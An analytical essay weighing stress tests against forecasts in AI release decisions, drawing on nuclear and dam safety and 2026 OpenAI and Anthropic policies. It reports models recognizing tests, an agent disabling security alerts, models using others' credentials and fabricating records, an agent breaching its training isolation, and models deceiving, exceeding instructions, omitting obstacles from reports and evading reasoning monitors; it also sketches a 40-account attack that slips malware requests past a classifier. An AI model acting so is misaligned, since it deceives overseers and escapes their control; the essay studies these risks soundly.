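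Knowledge of the physics also helps an engineer vouch for conditions between two tests. Suppose a tester measures failure rates f₁ and f₂ at two levels of a stressor that are a distance h apart. If the failure rate can't change by more than L for each unit of stress, then anywhere between the two levels it is at most:

**(f₁ + f₂ + L × h) / 2**

Suppose a hypothetical model fails in 0.1% of conversations after 50 messages and in 0.3% after 100. If its failure rate couldn't change by more than 0.01 percentage points per message, it could never exceed 0.45% between those lengths, ignoring measurement error. But nobody knows such a limit for a language model, so these two tests can't rule out a 50% failure rate after exactly 73 messages.

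That would be surprising, and many response curves for AI are smoother than this. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, became steadily easier to attack with every tenfold increase in attempts. Nuclear plants also have cliff edges, and most European countries didn't find theirs for natural hazards despite knowing the physics. But an engineer usually knows where to look for a sudden change, such as the top of a flood wall or the capacity of a battery, while an AI tester often has to find one by trial and error.

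A developer therefore has to rely on testing where a nuclear operator could rely on calculation. It should test at closely spaced levels and be reluctant to extrapolate beyond the last level tested. A tester can make a chatbot fail thousands of times at little cost and without hurting anybody, which no operator can do with a reactor. This advantage shrinks for agents that work on long tasks.

### Structures can't recognize a test

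If an engineer fills a reservoir to the brim and the dam holds, she has good evidence that it can hold the same amount of water in a flood, because a dam's strength doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and this evaluation awareness could make it behave better or worse in the test than in use.

The dam's owner can therefore put the failure rate from a test into the formula for expected harm. An AI developer has to allow for an error of unknown size, which it can't reduce by running more trials. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of 10,000 test runs. The statistical margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. But if the model recognized every run as a test, and misbehaves half as often when it recognizes one, the true rate outside tests is 2%.

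A developer should therefore check its tests against records of real use where it has them, and leave a wider safety margin where it doesn't.

The people who run a stress test can distort it, even though the dam or nuclear plant itself can't. Galbusera and colleagues observe that nuclear operators have an interest in overestimating their safety margins to avoid paying for improvements, and they regard outside review as central to the process for this reason. AI developers have much the same incentive. An outside reviewer of their tests must therefore look for wishful thinking by the company as well as signs that the model recognized the test.

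### Copies of a model share their faults

Two dams on different rivers usually differ in rock, design and weather, but 1,000 companies using the same version of a model all use the same weights.

Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. On average, one agent fails per day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is roughly one in nine million. But if every failure comes from a single fault that affects all the agents, there is a 0.1% chance each day that all 1,000 fail together. The average is still one failure per day, but 1,000 simultaneous failures could easily do more than 1,000 times as much harm as one, because there would be too few experts to help everyone.

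Shared faults make each test more valuable. A dam inspector has to study every site, but a tester who finds a fault in one copy of a model has found it in all of them, and the developer of a hosted model can fix every copy at once. The fault may still affect customers differently, because they give their agents different tools and instructions. Shared faults also make forecasting harder. A forecaster can't treat customers as separate risks, the way an insurer might treat houses in different towns, and has to estimate the chance of a shared failure and the damage it would do.

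Nuclear plants have a milder form of this problem. The four reactors with the shortest time margins, two at Olkiluoto and two at Forsmark, all depend on electricity to cool the core. The Commission's summary also says that at most sites with several reactors, the original design did not consider an accident at more than one of them at once. It suggests extra equipment and trained staff for that case. An AI developer might similarly check whether it could help all its customers on the same day.

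### Nuclear plants also change and have enemies

A defender of the comparison could reply that these differences come from assuming that a nuclear plant stays the same once it is built. Engineers keep modifying plants, so one that has operated for 40 years may differ a good deal from its original design. The stress tests themselves led to new pumps, generators and emergency centres. ENSREG still monitors these improvements, usually through status reports every two years.

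Plants also have to withstand deliberate attacks. European officials kept terrorism out of the safety tests, as World Nuclear News reported, but EU governments set up a separate group to study it. According to the European Commission, that group considered physical protection, deliberate aircraft crashes, cyber-attacks, emergency planning, and exercises and training.

This is a good objection to the idea that AI is unlike every older technology. But it supports the distinction between attackers and nature, because the nuclear authorities used different methods for the two. Their safety tests produced margins in hours, while their review of deliberate attacks produced recommendations and good practices. An AI developer could make the same distinction. Fabricated facts in ordinary conversations are somewhat like floods, since nobody is trying to cause them, and the developer can estimate their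 frequency from past conversations. It needs the worst-case approach for jailbreaks, which people attempt deliberately.

The safety tests' analysis of power loss did apply to attacks. A plant that has lost all power has the same number of hours to restore it whether a storm or a saboteur cut the line, unless the saboteur also damaged something else. The Commission notes that the tests covered many of the indirect effects of an aircraft crash in this way, although operators generally didn't assess the crashes themselves.

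The difference in lifetimes can disappear too. A hospital might build its patient-monitoring system around a particular model, and a manufacturer might put one in machinery that stays in use for 20 years. They could be reluctant to switch to a better model because they would have to retest everything connected to it. The old model would then stay in use as long as the system around it. The hospital or manufacturer would be in much the same position as a dam designer, and would do well to find out how the system fails before trying to predict the next 20 years.

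### Which lessons still apply to AI?

The nuclear method that transfers best is to assume that a safeguard has failed without first settling how. A developer can switch off a classifier in a simulation and measure how soon the model could do serious harm. It can then compare that with how long its staff would take to notice a real failure and respond:

**time margin = shortest time to serious harm − time to notice and respond**

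When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its simulated company network, the median successful attack took about 15 hours. If a developer needed a full day to notice that its safeguards were down and cut off access, at least half of those attacks would have finished first. The developer should base its margin on the fastest attack, because the median doesn't show how quickly an attack can succeed. The simulated network had no security staff, so real attacks might take longer. The developer can calculate this margin without predicting who will disable the safeguards or how likely that is.

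In the Niger study, representatives of the countries that would depend on the water projects chose the 20% limit that defined failure, and the analysts then measured performance against it. Frontier developers generally set their own limits, although other people would suffer most of the harm from a successful attack. Outsiders could help choose the acceptable failure rate even if they know nothing about machine learning, just as a government can decide how large a loss of electricity it will accept without knowing how to model a river.

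Developers can also copy decision scaling's order of work, stress-testing first and forecasting second, even where its probabilities don't apply. The Niger analysts found that they needed only basin-wide averages. A developer might find that its model is equally hard to jailbreak in every language but much easier to jailbreak after 50 attempts. Its forecasters could then concentrate on how many attempts an attacker is likely to make, rather than on which countries users will come from. If they had forecast first, they might have spent most of their time on users' countries.

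Outside reviewers should ask for numbers to back any claim of a safety margin. Most countries in the nuclear stress tests merely asserted that they had a margin against natural hazards beyond the design basis, and their regulators repeated the claim. An AI developer that says its safeguards have "ample margin" should be able to name the stressor, the level at which the model fails, and the level the developer expects in use.

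European regulators reassess natural hazards at least every ten years. A frontier developer has to repeat its tests whenever the model or its tools change, so it can't copy that interval.

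## Should stress tests replace forecasts in a release decision, or supplement them?

A developer's stress tests and forecasts may support different release decisions, even if it repeats the tests many times. For example, skilled attackers might get past a new model's safeguards one time in five in testing, while forecasters expect very few skilled attackers to try. The developer would hold the model back if it trusted the tests more, and release it if it trusted the forecasts more.

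The best arguments about which to trust, stress tests or forecasts, come from work on related questions, such as how governments should plan for AI. They need some adapting before they apply to a release decision.

### Tests should lead, because nobody agrees on the probabilities

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, criticizes "predict-then-act" planning, in which planners make a forecast and then choose the plan that suits it. Under deep uncertainty, this tends to fail because the people involved either can't agree on a forecast and get stuck, or base their plan on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

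The alternative is robust decision making. Planners test several candidate plans against hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions under which each plan fails. They ask which plan performs well enough across many futures and what they are willing to give up for it. They don't have to agree on how likely each future is. Decision scaling, the method from the Niger study, follows the same reasoning.

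Mengesha applies this to AI companies' safety policies, and especially to how companies and governments would respond together after prevention failed. The paper doesn't propose a rule for releasing models, but a supporter of such a rule could argue as follows.

If testers report that a model fails in 20% of expert attacks, a sceptical team can check the result by repeating the attacks. But nobody can check a forecast that one session in a million will be an expert attack before the model is released, and Narayanan and Kapoor would add that nobody can ever check such forecasts for the worst harms. A developer can also fix a weakness without agreeing with anyone about who would have exploited it. A company that wants to release a model can always make the risk look acceptable by assuming fewer attackers, but it can't so easily dismiss a failure that outsiders have reproduced.

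Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups of players had to contribute money to avoid a shared climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players were unsure where the threshold for disaster lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Competing AI developers might likewise find it easier to agree on safeguards if tests had shown where their models become dangerous. The comparison is loose, though, because a test locates the threshold for one model, while the point at which society is in danger depends on much more than that model.

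The main difficulty with this position is deciding which futures count as "plausible". If half of all sessions were expert attacks, probably no current model would be safe enough to release. A developer that dismisses this future as absurd is making a forecast, if only a rough one. Robust decision making also tests plans rather than models, so a developer using it for a release would have to simulate how users, attackers and its own staff would behave. A stress test of the model supplies only part of that. Mengesha doesn't think that tests are enough either, citing research by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who found that even sophisticated evaluations of a model's abilities don't capture how risk develops in the world, particularly when attackers adapt.

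### Scenarios should lead, because a test has to be about something

Someone has to think of an expert attack before anyone can measure how often a model fails under it. Touzet and colleagues, who want developers to build explicit risk models, would therefore start with a path to harm and use tests to fill in some of its steps.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* makes a similar argument about government policy. The group, which also wrote AI 2027, asks anybody with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, and to keep asking what happens next. In one of its own scenarios, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform human programmers. It then realized that a reliable agreement would be much harder without technology to check that both sides were complying,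 and much of that technology didn't exist. The group therefore revised the scenario to include a crash programme to build it.

A developer could examine its release plan in the same way. Suppose it intends to block requests for malicious software with a classifier and suspend any account that keeps trying. In one plausible story, a criminal opens 40 accounts and uses each to request a different, harmless-looking part of the program. The classifier flags none of the requests, no account is suspended, and the criminal puts the parts together. If the developer tested the classifier only on requests for complete programs, the results don't show whether it would stop this attack. Testers can use the story to add a new stressor, the number of accounts, and the staff who monitor misuse have a reason to compare accounts.

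Scenarios can also show that a test comes too late. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a law that makes developers pay for the harm their AI causes. In AI 2027, the law makes little difference because the most dangerous system is one that the company uses internally for research. A test just before public release would have the same weakness. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A pre-release test would never have been run on that model.

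The group concedes that a story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, and that people tend to overrate the chance of events they can easily picture. It compares a scenario to the blueprint in a bid for a building contract, which a client can reasonably demand but which isn't enough to win the contract. The comparison seems to fit a release decision too. The story of the 40 accounts doesn't indicate whether five criminals or 5,000 will try the trick, and a test might show that the parts don't work when the criminal combines them. A developer that relied mainly on scenarios could also spend all its time on the most vivid one.

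### Each method has its own job

Williams and colleagues treat deployment simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, which looks for failures too rare for the simulation to catch. This distinction is between two kinds of test, but the simulation produces a forecast, so it is a small step to conclude that tests and forecasts in general serve different purposes.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar division. Fixed tests track known problems from one model to the next, while monitoring of real work shows how models behave across a much wider range of tasks. For example, OpenAI found an agent that had disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. Few testers would have thought to create that misunderstanding. OpenAI also runs auditor agents, AI systems that keep altering a task to provoke a model into misbehaving. These agents have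 caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a new test for it.

The company also reports that models that often "metagame", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task, obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models look worse than they were, but models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. If this holds more widely, tests are better at showing which of two models is safer than at predicting how many failures either will cause. That is enough for a developer that only wants its new model to be no worse than the old one, but a developer with an absolute limit on failures needs to predict how many there will be.

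*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under researchers' direction, recommends using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. It also recommends that planners decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider. One suggested trigger is AI systems automating more than half of AI research. The review notes that two people who accept the same forecast may still decide differently because they have different values and options. The review is about national strategy, but a developer could set triggers for a release in the same way.

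A developer can give stress tests and forecasts separate roles and still not know what to do when they conflict. Even if forecasters' estimates of the number of expert attacks differ by a factor of 1,000, the developer has to release the model or hold it back.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer will accept at most 100 serious failures per million sessions. Its testers have measured how often the model fails in three kinds of session, and two forecasters have estimated how common each kind will be. The figures are invented.

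| Kind of session | Failure rate | Sessions, forecaster A | Failures, A | Sessions, forecaster B | Failures, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.001% | 999,000 | 10 | 990,000 | 9.9 |
| Persistent misuse | 0.5% | 999 | 5 | 9,000 | 45 |
| Expert attack | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | about 15 | 1,000,000 | about 255 |

Forecaster A would release the model and forecaster B would not, although they accept the same test results. Measuring the 20% more precisely wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about the number of attacks.

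The developer could average the two forecasts. With equal weights, it would expect 135 failures and hold the model back. If it gave A's forecast a weight of 65%, it would expect just under 100 and release. At 60% it would still hold the model back, and nobody is likely to have a good reason for choosing one of these weights over the other.

A better option is to look for a safeguard that makes the disagreement matter less. Suppose the developer adds one, and new tests show that it cuts the failure rate under expert attack from 20% to 0.5%. B now expects five failures from expert attacks instead of 200, and about 60 in total. A still expects about 15. Both accept the release, though they disagree as much as before about the number of expert attacks.

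They may not agree that the safeguard is worthwhile. By A's forecast, it prevents about one failure in every five million sessions. If it also blocks security researchers who need the model for legitimate work, A could reasonably want to release the model without it.

Even here the forecasts have a use, because they tell the testers how good the safeguard has to be. If f is the failure rate under expert attack, B's total stays within the limit when:

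**9.9 + 45 + 1,000 × f ≤ 100, so f ≤ about 4.5%**

About 67 independent expert attacks without a success would support that figure, by the rule of three. If B expected 10,000 expert attacks instead of 1,000, the highest acceptable rate would be about 0.45%, and the testers would need roughly 660 attacks without a success. A developer that ran its tests without a forecast wouldn't know whether 67 attacks were enough.

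If no such safeguard exists, the developer can turn the question round and ask how many expert attacks, E, it would take to exceed the limit. With B's figure for persistent misuse:

**9.9 + 45 + 0.2 × E = 100, so E ≈ 225**

The forecasters then only have to judge whether there will be more or fewer than about 225 expert attacks per million sessions, which is easier than estimating the number itself. A and B are still on opposite sides of that threshold, but a third forecaster who believed the number was between 5 and 100 could approve the release without a more precise estimate.

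The same figure can help the developer decide when to restrict access after release. If its monitoring catches one expert attack in five, 45 detected attacks per million sessions would mean the model had reached the limit. The developer should restrict access well before then, because experts are good at hiding and its monitoring may catch fewer than one in five.

### What the example leaves out

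The limit of 100 treats every failure as equally bad. Suppose instead that a failure does $100 of damage in ordinary use, $1,000 under persistent misuse and $1 million under expert attack, and that the developer will accept $100,000 of damage per million sessions. The expected damage is then:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | $206,000 | $200 million |
| With the safeguard | $11,000 | $5 million |

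A now accepts release only with the safeguard, while B refuses either way. Adding the safeguard brought the forecasters into agreement when they counted failures, but it no longer does.

Expert attacks cause almost all of the damage. In A's forecast without the safeguard, there is one expert attack per million sessions, which accounts for only about 1% of the failures but 97% of the expected damage. If A is wrong about that rate by a factor of ten, the expected damage changes almost tenfold. The severity figure matters just as much, and neither the stress test nor the forecast of sessions supplies it. A developer that did both carefully but guessed the severity would have a poor estimate of the risk.

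The example also assumes that the developer knows every failure rate exactly. If the rate in ordinary use were 0.01% instead of 0.001%, ordinary users alone would cause about 100 failures. To support the 0.001% figure, the developer would need roughly 300,000 ordinary sessions without a failure. Deployment simulation can run that many sessions, but a team of expert testers can't.

Attackers would also adapt to the safeguard, so the 0.5% rate might not last. And because the limit applies per million sessions, a model with 100 million sessions a day could stay within it and still fail 10,000 times a day.

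Finally, the calculation leaves out the benefits of release. If hospitals would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their networks, holding it back would leave some of those weaknesses in place. Forecasters would have to estimate that harm as well, and people who trust only tests would have just as much reason to doubt the estimate.

### What do the EU code and the companies' own rules require?

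The EU's code of practice calls for developers to use several methods together: scenarios of how a serious risk could come about, evaluations of the model, and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the code and California's law. OpenAI draws on model evaluations, outside research, expert advice and experience with models already in use. It first models the paths to serious harm, then uses them to decide how to evaluate the risks before release. It also estimates the probability and severity of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, and from loss of control over AI.

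OpenAI's internal rule relies less openly on probabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the next level, Critical, it has to do this during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

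The capability levels are based on scenarios. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Someone had to decide that this ability was dangerous before anyone could test for it. Judging whether a developer has "sufficiently" minimized the risk also requires a forecast. In the invented example, A could sincerely believe that the developer had done so without the safeguard, and B could sincerely disagree.

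OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the route from training to release in three stages. The details in the table come from 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main checks and protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in a closed environment | Isolation from the internet and constant monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their normal work | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model, plus replays of past coding tasks |
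| External deployment | The public and other organizations | More safety tests, automated attacks, outside testers for the most capable models, and a review of warnings from internal use |

A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. After release, OpenAI's investigators look for misuse across multiple accounts, which might catch a criminal who uses 40 accounts. Nearly everything OpenAI describes is a test or a form of monitoring. That makes sense for the early stages, when the company controls the conditions, but a wider release brings in users whose behaviour OpenAI has to predict.

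The three stages also provide evidence that could not come from any test before a public release. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the task took about two and a half hours. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But in September, staff probably spent most of the time deciding what to do, and a faster cutoff doesn't shorten that decision. A drill could measure how long the decision takes without a forecast of how often such incidents will happen.

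OpenAI hopes eventually to justify its decisions with safety cases, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". Aviation and nuclear power already use them. The company calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching those industries' rigour will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and not internal or external deployment.

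A safety case for release would need both tests and forecasts. For the invented model, the safety case would mainly claim that failures will stay below 100 per million sessions. Tests would support the failure rates, and records of earlier models would support the forecast of how people will use this one. A drill would support the claim that staff would notice a rise in expert attacks before it reached 225. Writing a safety case wouldn't improve a weak forecast, but it would make it harder for a developer to leave the forecast out.

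Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic, in a paper published on 13 November 2026, criticized single-prompt tests much as Conley and Chang do and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

Mengesha reports that Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, and regards this as a weakening of the company's commitments. A reasonable argument for the rule is that criminals who can use a competitor's unprotected model gain little from an unprotected Claude, so releasing it adds less harm. But that argument depends on a forecast of which models criminals will use, and no stress test of Claude can check it. If every developer adopted the same rule, one careless release could lower safeguards across the industry.

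Developers sometimes slow down even when no test has failed. Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). OpenAI also said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New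 Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

This is the clearest recent case of tests leading a release decision. The reported reasons compare the model with earlier ones or with OpenAI's own standards, and none of them is an estimate of how much harm the release would have done. A developer can sometimes do without such an estimate. If people would use the old and new models in the same way, and the new one fails at least as often under every condition x, then it will do at least as much harm whatever the probabilities are:

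**if f_new(x) ≥ f_old(x) for every x, then Σ p(x) × f_new(x) × s(x) ≥ Σ p(x) × f_old(x) × s(x)**

No developer can test every condition, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been safer than its predecessor in some of them. But when a new model does clearly worse on important tests and customers can keep using the old one, holding back the new model is a sensible default. Doing so mostly means going without whatever the new model did better.

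This reasoning is less helpful when the results are mixed, as they were for the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it cancelled GPT-6.1. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main findings from OpenAI's system card, the document that reports a model's test results. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI also found the model easier to jailbreak and adjusted its refusals in response.

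GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore worse than GPT-6 Astra in several ways, and one of them, incomplete reports to users, resembles a reason OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1. Releasing GPT-6.2 may still have been right, since the problem may have been milder in that model and OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. But a ranking of test scores can't justify the decision, because the model did worse on some tests and OpenAI had to judge whether that mattered. That judgement requires at least a rough idea of how often users will rely on an incomplete report and how much that will harm them.

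The greater evaluation awareness also makes the similar alignment scores harder to interpret. Thezvi reads them as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That could be right, but OpenAI found that some models behave better in use than in tests, which is a reason not to assume it.

Jackson approves of the decision on GPT-6.1 but objects that a private company shouldn't have been the one to make it. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve this objection, because people who agreed on the expected number of failures could still disagree about whether 100 per million was acceptable, and OpenAI bears only part of the harm if it judges this wrongly.

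Outsiders have since gained some access to OpenAI's evidence. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
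- Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Staff could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. All four claims concern what training has done, what tests reveal or what has already happened. None is a forecast of what the public will do with a model, and the first assessments cover training and internal use. These assessments could improve the evidence about failure rates a good deal without bringing A and B closer together.

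OpenAI has also proposed an industry-wide rule requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports.

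With a threshold of this kind, regulators would not have to forecast when dangerous models will arrive, because they could wait until a model reached the threshold. But D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with the same ordinary test score can behave very differently under stress, and the same is probably true of models with the same perplexity. A regulator could therefore use the threshold to decide when to demand evidence about safeguards. To judge whether that evidence was good enough, the regulator would still need stress tests of the particular model and some estimate of who would use it.
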